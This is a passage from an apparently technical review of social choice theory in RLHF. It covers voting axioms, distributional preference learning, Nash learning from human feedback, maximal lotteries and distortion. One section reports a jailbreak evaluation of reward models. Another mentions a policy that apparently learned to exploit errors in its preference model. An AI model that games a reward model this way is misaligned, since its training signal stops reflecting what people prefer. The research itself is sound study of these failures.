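Evi Micha presented the results of Ge and colleagues at AAAI, a general AI conference, in 2025. Her one-page summary goes further than the NeurIPS paper. She concludes by advising practitioners that "it may be time to reconsider which algorithms are used" when people's preferences differ. Practitioners could reply that the existing algorithms work well.

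In the preprint *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses. Developers usually collect data this way because labelling is expensive. The annotator may differ from pair to pair, and the verdicts may form cycles. The researchers prove that Bradley-Terry fitting with unrestricted scores then satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies Condorcet consistency, meaning that a response that beats every other by majority is ranked first.

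The result follows from the link with the Borda count. If each pair of responses has a single verdict, a response's Borda score is its number of wins, which is also its Copeland score. The two rules then coincide, so the Borda count satisfies both axioms because Copeland's rule does.

The weakness is in what "majority" means here. With one verdict per pair, the majority is a single person. The theorem guarantees that the fit follows the recorded verdicts, but those may not match what most annotators think. Take three annotators who rank A over B over C and two who rank B over C over A, and let a randomly chosen annotator judge each pair. There are three possible results:

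- The verdicts give the true majority ranking, A, B, C, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.
- B beats both of the others and comes first with probability 40%.
- The verdicts form a cycle and all three responses tie with probability 24%.

The fit satisfies the axiom every time, yet it recovers the view of the majority in little more than a third of cases.

Collecting one verdict per pair removes disagreement from each comparison but not from the dataset. A reward model applies the same feature weights to all prompts, and different annotators judge similar pairs on different prompts. With enough data, the fit averages over those annotators much as if each had judged every pair. Ge and colleagues found their violations in this situation.

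Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that, under their assumption, the fit still violates Pareto optimality and majority consistency. They consider this unimportant because their version of Pareto optimality requires the fit to match every verdict, which is impossible when the verdicts form a cycle. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection about unanimous preferences, since one can't tell from a single verdict per pair which preferences are unanimous. They also describe the good behaviour of RLHF as "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labelling, and warn that it could disappear if developers collect several verdicts per pair.

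For that case, Xiao and colleagues recommend fitting the reward to the majority preference on each pair, and prove that this satisfies all four axioms. Ge and colleagues had found that the same loss violates Pareto optimality. The results don't conflict, because Ge and colleagues require linear rewards, while Xiao and colleagues let each response have its own score. Which result is more relevant depends on which assumption is closer to a real reward model, and for scoring new responses that is the linear assumption.

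Xiao and colleagues end by questioning whether rankings are the right thing to study, since a language model produces a range of responses with different probabilities. They suggest that if three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, the model should give the first answer 60% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores match the annotators in this way whenever a single set of scores can reproduce all the pairwise percentages. When no single set can, they propose splitting the annotators into groups that are each consistent and averaging the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. Standard RLHF, which they try to defend, doesn't always produce that average and so fails their new criterion.

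### Measuring the violations on real data

Neither paper measured how often a fitted reward goes against its annotators, but Nasipuri and colleagues did so in October 2026. They also worked on linear social choice, which *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) discusses too, and addressed two practical problems with LCPO. The first is the amount of computation it needs. Ranking 2,000 responses by filling one place at a time could require solving about two million separate optimisation problems. The second is the assumption that every annotator's ranking is feasible. If no weights respect all the unanimous preferences, LCPO returns nothing.

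Their solution is to let each response depart from the linear formula by its own correction, which they call slack:

r(a) = θ · x_a + s_a

A linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, finds the weights and corrections with the smallest total slack. Each response that wins a unanimous or majority preference must score at least a fixed margin above the loser. Where majority preferences form cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never drops a unanimous one. A solution always exists, and the corrected reward satisfies Pareto optimality and the three majority axioms (pairwise majority, Condorcet and majority consistency).

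A new response has no correction, so a developer can use only the weights, and the guarantees don't apply to the weights alone. Minimising slack can even produce poor weights. In one of the paper's examples, a single annotator ranks four responses that have one feature, and the solution with the least total slack has a weight that reverses four of the six preferences. A second program also penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong or satisfies by too small a margin. In the example, its solution has more slack (4.95 instead of 3.03) but reverses only two preferences, the fewest possible.

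"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" first tested both programs on artificial data with 50 responses, 25 features and 11 annotators, over 20 random runs. The second program had the fewest violations and linear Bradley-Terry the most, and the gap widened as the annotators disagreed more.

For real preferences, they used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups deliberating on public questions. The dataset has 2,710 cases in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. In each trial, the authors sampled 500 questions, turned the 2,000 statements into vectors of 768 features with an existing text-embedding model, and fitted one set of weights. They then dropped the corrections and counted how many preferences the weights reversed:

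| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous | Other majority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 s |
| Least slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 s |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 s |

In the introduction, the authors call the improvement a 16.12% reduction, but it is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%. In relative terms, the new method removes about 92% of the reversals.

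The Bradley-Terry row matters more to Ge and colleagues' argument because it shows that a linear reward can overrule unanimous groups on real preferences, even when no one has constructed near-copies to cause this. Such reversals were uncommon. The percentages imply that about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, so 2.24% comes to roughly 17 reversals per trial of 500 questions. Reversals of split majorities were ten times as frequent, but whether those are errors depends on how much weight a minority should have.

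The comparison between methods is less convincing. The authors calculated the percentages on the same 500 questions they used for fitting, and 768 weights can fit those questions closely without predicting preferences on new ones. The measure also favours the new programs, which are designed to match the majority preferences it counts, while Bradley-Terry fits all five annotators' choices, including those of the minority. Bradley-Terry fitted to majority verdicts, the repair that both earlier papers discuss, would have been a fairer comparison, but the authors tested only the standard version. They also used fixed text embeddings and didn't train a language model on any of the rewards, so they didn't measure how the reversals affect a model's answers.

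## Social choice papers under open review at ICLR

A search found no rejected or withdrawn ICLR submission that applies social choice or game theory to alignment, even though ICLR should be the best place to find one because it publishes the reviews of rejected and withdrawn papers. The search also found no reviews or meta-reviews of the two accepted papers described below. The evidence from ICLR therefore covers only accepted papers, but it still gives some idea of what the conference accepts. One paper combines a theorem with a new method and an experiment on language models, and the other relies on theorems alone.

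### Preferences that depend on something the reward model can't see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include an annotator's identity, their instructions or a passing error of judgement. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference.

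The paper's opening example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes, and the information is worth 10 to each low-income user and −1 to each high-income user, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But users prefer the alternative in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is lower for the Pell Grant information and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

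In the formal model, a response a has a utility u(a, z) that depends on the hidden context z. The data show only how often a beats b across all values of z. Bradley-Terry fitting was already linked to the Borda count, here expressed as an average win rate, when annotators disagree. The main theorem extends this link to any hidden influence, under the same idealised conditions as before, with unlimited data.

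The Borda count can differ from average utility even when every majority agrees with the average, as in this example from the paper's appendix:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | Always 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Response a beats each of the others 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. Majorities and averages both rank the responses a, b, c, but the fitted reward ranks b first. The Borda count measures how often a response wins, but not by how much.

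No other method of learning from comparisons can always recover average utility either. Suppose b is better than a by 3 for half the annotators and worse by 1 for the rest. In a second population, b is better by 1 for half and worse by 3 for the rest. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so their comparison data are identical, but b has the higher average in the first and a in the second. The fitted order does match average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response.

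Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. In the earlier example with five annotators, the three who prefer A could falsely rank B last, and A would then win with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this a key implication in their abstract, but they take it from the voting literature and don't test it.

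Developers have limited scope to avoid these problems by switching voting rules, because pairwise percentages omit much of what a ranking contains. Suppose one annotator ranks B, A, C and another ranks C, A, B. Every pair is split evenly, as it would be if they ranked A, B, C and C, B, A. The first places go to B and C in the first case and to A and C in the second, so a rule that counts first places can't be applied using the percentages alone. The appendix proves that Borda is essentially the only rule awarding points by position that can be computed from pairwise percentages, though Copeland's rule, which doesn't award points that way, also works.

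### The added method and the jailbreak experiment

The authors' proposed remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability that a beats b is

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide spread is meant to indicate that people's verdicts on a response depend on hidden context, which is information missing from the model's input. More examples would not remove this spread, because they would be missing the same information.

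The theorem is about standard fitting and doesn't show that DPL works. The paper leaves open when DPL estimates the spread correctly. The formula also treats the scores of a and b as independent draws, although in the paper's model the same hidden context affects both.

They first tried DPL on artificial data. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth a, and higher ones are worth either 2a or nothing, depending on a coin toss. Every option is therefore worth a on average, and the best option is 1. Yet its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as option 0.45's. The standard fit followed the Borda count closely. In a talk about the work, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described the fitted score as peaking just before the noisy region above 0.8. DPL correctly gave the options in that region a wide spread of scores.

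The second experiment concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. It uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. When a single reward model learns from both halves, the objective behind each judgement is hidden context.

At first, the reward models could infer the objective, which was meant to be hidden, because most prompts in the harmlessness half tried to elicit harmful behaviour. GPT-3.5 was therefore used to relabel a random half of the data using the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 applied the same objective as the original annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time.

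The authors then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B into several reward models. They tested these on 187 pairs of existing responses to jailbreak prompts, each pairing a safe response with a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model's scores match human annotators' preferences on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

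| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

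Both DPL models did worse than the standard model when judged by their average scores. The improvement came from risk aversion, which meant judging each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. A response that is helpful but harmful has a wide distribution and so gets a low score. With the categorical model, the number of harmful responses preferred fell from the standard model's 47 to 25, while accuracy fell by two percentage points. The mean-and-variance model reduced the number only to 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

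DPL was more consistent at detecting hidden context. The measure was r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves account for. In the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical model showed the same pattern, with 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In his talk, Hadfield-Menell called detection "kind of the main utility" of the method.

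The jailbreak result is narrower than the abstract suggests. The paper says DPL "significantly reduces subsequent jailbreak vulnerability", but no chatbot was trained on any of these rewards. The experiment measured only which of two existing responses a reward model preferred. The dataset was also altered to strengthen the effect being studied, so the experiment can't show how much hidden context matters in the original data.

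*Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, which the same authors presented at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modelling, already included the experiment. The two abstracts are the same apart from a link to code and data in the ICLR version, and both include the Borda theorem, DPL and the jailbreak result. The main visible change is the title, which begins with the method in the ICLR version. The authors are therefore unlikely to have added the experiment to turn a workshop paper into a conference paper, and the workshop version may have been a shortened form of the ICLR submission.

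Later theorists have cited the paper for its analysis of standard fitting. Xiao and colleagues list it among the results showing that reward modelling violates voting axioms, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* cites it for the link with the Borda count.

### More flexible rewards can still overrule a unanimous preference

ICLR's site lists *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, by Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy, as a poster at the 2026 conference. The paper builds on Ge and colleagues' finding that a linear reward can violate Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a more flexible reward or better data would prevent this.

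Hollender and Kraiczy also change who the voters are. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, written principles guide the comparisons between responses. They treat each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter. This makes Pareto optimality more relevant, since three principles will often agree on a pair of responses, which hundreds of annotators seldom do. If Pareto optimality were violated, a response could get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

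The negative result covers polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. The counterexample has two principles, one with two thirds of the weight. That principle prefers responses with more of a feature x, and the other prefers responses with more of a feature y. One response is at (0, 0), and a near-copy has slightly more of both features. Both principles prefer the near-copy to the original, but they disagree about every other pair of responses.

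The authors place the remaining responses so that those with more x have much less y. If the copy were identical to the original, the best-fitting reward would be

r(x, y) = −x − y

The reward −x − y penalises the features that the principles favour. It fits well because the options ranked highest by the principle with more weight have so little y that this reward also ranks them first. Moving the copy slightly away from the original changes the best-fitting reward only slightly, so the copy still scores lower than the original, even though both principles rank it higher.

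With few responses, a higher-degree polynomial could avoid the violation, so the construction adds responses as the degree rises. For degree d it uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 14 for a cubic. Each degree has a dataset that causes a violation, but no single dataset causes one for every degree. A polynomial of high enough degree can give every response in a fixed set its own score. If the dataset also includes a comparison of every pair under every principle, the Bradley-Terry fit then respects unanimous preferences.

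The abstract on ICLR's site mentions only polynomials, but a version revised after submission extends the Pareto result to neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. This partly answers the objection that real reward models are not linear. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the result also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

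The revised version attributes the violations to a limit on the size of the weights. When principles conflict over a pair of responses, any large difference in score adds heavily to the loss because it contradicts one of them. This keeps the weights small, so fitting puts weight where it reduces the loss most. Frequent comparisons, and those between very different responses, therefore have the most influence.

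A budget can cause a violation even with a single principle. Suppose the principle gives the first feature a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1. Responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.05, 0.05) then score 0.2, 0 and 0.04. If the fitted weights must have a combined length of 1, the best weights are about 1.00 and 0.02. Nearly all the weight goes to the first feature, which separates the first response from the other two. The third response now scores below the second, which reverses the principle's ranking of the two.

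### Balanced data that restores Pareto optimality

A comparison between two responses has a direction, which is the mix of features in which they differ, and a length, which is how far apart the responses are. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions equally and have equal lengths, and if at least two principles point in different directions. The theorem covers Bradley-Terry and many other losses, and the guarantee also holds for responses that aren't in the training data.

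The proof uses the symmetry of such data. For weights of a given length, the loss from each principle depends only on the angle between the weights and that principle, and a smaller angle gives a smaller loss. Suppose the fitted weights reverse a preference that all the principles share. Turning the weights towards the shared preference, without changing their length, can then reduce their angle to every principle. This lowers every principle's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

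The directions and lengths of the comparisons both matter. The revised version shows that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate Pareto optimality even when the directions are uniform, if the lengths vary with direction. The authors used GPT-6 to complete the proof of this counterexample and then verified it themselves. Unequal lengths are easy to fix by rescaling each comparison before computing the loss, but uneven directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

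Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions, but the authors doubt it is desirable here. If 51% of the weight favours one direction and 49% another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first completely. A small shift in weight would switch it entirely to the second, and a compromise might be better.

The revised version has no experiments, and its appendices contain only related work and proofs, so it is unclear how far real preference data are from uniform, or how close they must be for the guarantee to be useful. The theorem assumes continuous coverage of every direction, which no finite dataset has, and the paper leaves the number of comparisons needed to future work. That number could be large because text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions.

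### Which objections each paper invites

Reviewers' objections to theory-first papers mostly concern missing experiments, unrealistic assumptions, novelty, clarity or fit with the conference. Without the reviews, nobody can tell which of these the two committees raised. The papers themselves show only where each was exposed:

| Objection | *Distributional Preference Learning* | *Enforcing Axioms* |
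|---|---|---|
| Missing experiments | It tests reward models but trains no chatbot | None in the revised version |
| Unrealistic assumptions | Unlimited data and a separate score for each response | Linear principles, fixed embeddings and uniform data |
| Novelty | Others had already linked Bradley-Terry to the Borda count | It builds on a known counterexample |
| Clarity | The abstract equates a reward model's preferences with a chatbot's vulnerability | The abstract on ICLR's site doesn't mention equal lengths |
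| Fit | Low risk, since it offers a method for language models | Moderate risk, since it offers advice on data but no test |

The novelty objection to the first paper is fairly strong. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had explored similar results in 2014, though without hidden context. Hollender and Kraiczy trace the link with the Borda count to a 2009 article in *Social Choice and Welfare*. A committee that gave little weight to the wider idea of hidden context could have seen DPL and the experiments as the main new contributions.

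At least two other axiomatic papers on alignment appeared at ICLR in 2026, and both include experiments. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim and colleagues (2026) seek rewards that represent groups in proportion to their size, and test their method on recommendation data and language models. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) derive models of human judgement from axioms. Their models matched or exceeded the accuracy of earlier ones in a kidney allocation task.

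Three of these four accepted papers have experiments. That doesn't show that experiments help papers get accepted, because rejected papers may include them just as often. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024), a purely conceptual paper, appeared at an ICLR workshop. It identifies differences between voting and RLHF that prevent well-known theorems from carrying over directly. It is unclear whether Dai and Fleisig also submitted it to the main conference.

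ICLR has almost certainly rejected some papers of this kind. If axiomatic alignment papers were accepted at the same rate as other submissions in 2026, the three accepted that year would imply about eight rejected or withdrawn. Finding them would require searching OpenReview by topic, since conference proceedings and most indexes list only accepted papers.

### How the 2026 disruption affects the scores

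Even with its reviews to hand, the reception of *Enforcing Axioms* would be harder to interpret than that of an ordinary ICLR paper, because the organisers reset that year's scores after reviewers' identities leaked. According to *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* (ICLR, 2025), the organisers learned of the security flaw on 27 November 2025 and had finished the reset by the following night.

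The organisers restored the scores from before the authors' replies because the flaw had existed since the reply period began, about three weeks earlier. After the leak, they received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and of reviewers who felt pressured to change their scores. Any change made in those weeks was suspect, but the reset also erased changes that reviewers had made for good reasons.

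This particularly affects theory-first papers. If a reviewer raised a low score after the authors explained a missing step in a proof that had seemed wrong, or added an experiment the reviewer wanted, the record would show only the low score. An acceptance with low scores could therefore mean that the authors' reply had persuaded the reviewers, that the new area chair expected it to, or that the area chair disagreed with the reviewers. The written exchanges are a better guide than the scores, since the new area chairs also relied on them.

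ICLR reports in its retrospective that the overall relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years. This suggests that the new area chairs didn't decide arbitrarily, but it doesn't show whether they judged any particular paper correctly.

The 2026 reviews also need some caution, because language models may have written some of them. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and emailed area chairs about those that both flagged as written entirely by a language model. Area chairs could consider the flags when judging a review's quality. These emails were private, so someone reading a request for more experiments on OpenReview may not know whether a person thought of it.

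## Nash learning from human feedback at ICML 2024

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) removes the reward model, which the papers on voting axioms examine for faults. It turns training into a game between two language models, proves that an algorithm called Nash-MD finds the game's equilibrium, and tests a version of the algorithm on a summarisation task. Almost all of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and ICML published the paper in 2024.

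### A game between two models

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) starts with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It is trained on the same comparisons as a reward model but doesn't require them to fit a single score for each response.

Each player in the game is a policy, meaning a language model viewed as a set of probabilities over responses, and its payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response to the other player's. NLHF looks for the policy π* with the best guaranteed payoff:

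π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π over π′)

No policy can guarantee that its responses will be preferred more than half the time, because the opponent could be an exact copy. A policy that guarantees at least half against any opponent is a Nash equilibrium strategy.

The game is most useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each response then beats the next with probability 2/3:

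| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B wins | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C wins | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A policy that always answers A loses to C two thirds of the time, and always answering B or C is just as easy to beat. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against it, A wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2 of the time, and so do B and C, so no opponent can win more than half the time.

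A reward model would give all three responses the same score, but if the A-B-C group grew to 34% and the others shrank to 33%, A would get the highest score and a policy that maximises reward would always answer A. The equilibrium would change only slightly, to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that NLHF better reflects the diversity of human preferences.

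That argument depends on the cycle. If 51% of people prefer A to B and there is no third response, the equilibrium policy always answers A, and the other 49% never get the response they prefer. In the earlier example with five annotators, it always gives the answer that two of them rank last. NLHF is therefore a form of majority rule that handles cycles sensibly but doesn't represent minorities in proportion to their size.

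"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" also argues against reward models on the grounds that their fitted scores depend on how often each pair appears in the data, whereas an ideal preference model gives the same probability however the pairs were chosen. The paper acknowledges that, with limited data, a preference model can also be less accurate on rare pairs.

The other argument applies even when the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices perfectly. Suppose responses X, Y and Z have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a policy must give X twice as often as Y. Mixing X and Y in that ratio earns an average score of 0.73, more than the 0.69 from always giving Z, but people would prefer Z to the mixture 50.5% of the time. Y's high score raises the mixture's average a lot, but Y can do no more than win each comparison it appears in. The required ratio is artificial, though a penalty for drifting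 from the original model can have a similar effect.

### How Nash-MD reaches the equilibrium

NLHF uses such a penalty, as RLHF does. If μ is the reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, the payoff becomes

P(π over π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ)

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty pulls the equilibrium towards the reference model, so the equal split above is exact only if there is no penalty or the reference model is evenly balanced.

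The obvious way to look for an equilibrium is to train the model against itself, but when preferences form a cycle, the model's answers can cycle too. A model that mostly answers A learns to answer C, then B, then A again. With many older algorithms, only the average of all past versions converges, and keeping many versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage.

Nash-MD trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference model instead. (MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation technique.) With step size η, it works as follows:

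1. For each response y, multiply π(y)^(1−ητ) by μ(y)^(ητ), then rescale the results to sum to 1. This is the blend.
2. Calculate each response's win rate against the blend.
3. Multiply the blend's probability for each response by e^(η × win rate) and rescale again. This is the new policy.
4. Repeat with a smaller η.

For example, a reference model for the cycle above might answer A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Training starts from the reference model, so the first blend is the same as the reference. Against it, A wins 50% of the time, B 43.3% and C 56.7%. With η = 1, the new probabilities are 59.9% for A, 18.7% for B and 21.4% for C. C gains because it beats A, the most common answer.

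The main theorem bounds the KL divergence D between the equilibrium and the current policy. After each step,

new D ≤ (1 − ητ) × old D + 2η²

The first term, which shrinks the distance, comes from blending in the reference model and from the equilibrium policy never losing to the blend in the penalised game. The second term allows for overshooting, which is why the steps must get smaller. If η at step t is 2/(τ(t + 2)), then after T steps D is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the bound, and the result holds for the latest policy, so old ones don't need to be stored.

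The proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate probability for every response and that all win rates are exact. The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, estimates its updates from sampled responses and takes a single gradient step where the theorem assumes a complete solution. It also blends the models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which doesn't give the same distribution as blending whole responses. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" leaves the effect of this difference to future work.

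Even if the theorem applied, it would guarantee little at the experiment's settings. With τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the bound on D is about 12.5. That would allow the trained policy to produce responses typical of the equilibrium hundreds of thousands of times less often than the equilibrium policy does.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues with first considering the idea of seeking this equilibrium. Munos and colleagues cite that paper and present Nash-MD as their new algorithm.

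### The summarisation experiment

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tests NLHF on summarizing Reddit posts. The experiment used a preference model and a reward model, each with three billion parameters and trained on 92,820 human comparisons. On test data, the preference model agreed with human ratings about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%. Copies of one smaller model, already fine-tuned to write summaries, were then trained for 10,000 steps with RLHF or a version of NLHF.

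The versions of Nash-MD-PG differed in how much of the reference model they blended into the opponent. At a share of 0, the model trained against itself, and at 1 it trained only against the reference. PaLM 2 Large, a bigger Google language model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match-up, giving a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Training method | Share of reference model | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against RLHF |
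|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play | 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Training against the reference only | 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Mixing a small share of the reference model into the training opponent worked best, and two of the settings clearly beat RLHF. The model trained only against the reference did badly, even though its sole objective was to beat the reference. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" suggests that this model may have learned to exploit errors in the preference model.

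Munos and colleagues write that they aren't trying to show one method is better. Their comparison with RLHF wouldn't support that claim, because the preference model was slightly more accurate than the reward model and the two methods used different penalty strengths. No people judged the final summaries. The experiment also doesn't test the main argument for NLHF, since it doesn't measure whether the annotators' preferences formed cycles or whether the trained models reflected their disagreements.

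Theory takes up more of the paper than the experiment does. In the main text, the experiment takes about one page, much of it a table, while the convergence result and its discussion take nearly two. The paper is 26 pages long, including about six pages of appendices with examples and proofs and a final appendix of four or five pages on the experiment.

### The equilibrium as a voting rule

The equilibrium of the game without a penalty is a voting rule that social choice theorists have studied since the 1960s. They call it a maximal lottery because it selects a probability distribution over the options instead of a single winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, Kreweras introduced the rule, Fishburn developed it, and other researchers have since rediscovered it under different names. Munos and colleagues do not cite Kreweras or Fishburn.

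*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) made the connection between NLHF and maximal lotteries explicit. The margin of A over B is the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery has a positive expected margin against it. If nobody is indifferent, the margin is 2 × P(A over B) − 1, so the policy with the best worst-case margin also has the best worst-case win probability. This is still true when some people are indifferent, provided they choose at random.

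This gives NLHF the known properties of maximal lotteries. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always selects it. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no deterministic method of ranking three or more options can satisfy a short list of basic requirements. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt, which shows that the method that produces maximal lotteries is the only one that satisfies versions of those requirements for lotteries, given certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries.

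Maximal lotteries are protected against exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are to the original. This limit matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each of three artificial populations. They compared RLHF with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a relative of NLHF that also aims for a maximal lottery:

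| Population | RLHF's answer | SPO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Red | Blue |
| The same people without green | Blue | Blue |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | Green | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two populations are the earlier five-annotator example with and without its third response. RLHF followed the Borda count in both. RLHF's choice of green in the cycle was arbitrary.

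These results confirm the algebra in a setting with three possible answers, but they don't show that the method finds a maximal lottery over open-ended text. SPO also had an easier task, because it used vote shares calculated directly from the data, while RLHF used a trained reward model.

*Jackpot!* seems to exist only as a preprint. The January 2025 version lists no venue, and Halpern and colleagues cited it as a preprint in June 2026.

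### A worst-case guarantee for welfare

The voting axioms take into account who prefers what, but not how strongly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much average utility a training method can lose by learning only from comparisons. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, and the reference list of *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) links to it in the conference proceedings.

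In their model, each annotator assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with β times the utility as the score. A higher β means more consistent choices. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion is at most (1/2 + o(1))β, where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as β grows, and that no method can guarantee less if each annotator makes only one comparison. RLHF without a drift penalty does worse. Halpern and colleagues summarize its worst-case distortion as at least about β and at most on the order of β².

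To see how the loss arises, let β = 10 and suppose 10% of annotators get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, while the other 90% get 0 from A and 0.023 from B. The first group almost always chooses A. The second group cares so little that it chooses B only 55.7% of the time. Overall, B wins 50.2% of comparisons, so the NLHF policy always answers B. But A's average utility is 0.1 and B's is 0.021, a ratio of nearly five, which is close to the maximum loss of β/2. The same comparison data could come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers B.

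The gap between NLHF and RLHF widens when a policy has to stay near a reference model. NLHF keeps its guarantee, while RLHF's distortion can be exponentially worse, and it has no upper limit if the pairs shown to annotators aren't independent draws from one distribution. Distortion is measured here against the best policy within a fixed limit on drift from the reference model. If the limit instead depended on how far each trained policy had moved, a method that changed nothing would be compared only with the reference model and would get a perfect score.

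This is the strongest theoretical argument for NLHF over RLHF, but it concerns worst cases. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the reference model, which is closer to ordinary practice. NLHF's guarantee is also not strong, even though it is optimal. At β = 10, the best possible policy could still provide about five times as much average utility as NLHF's policy.

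### Training algorithms and later analysis

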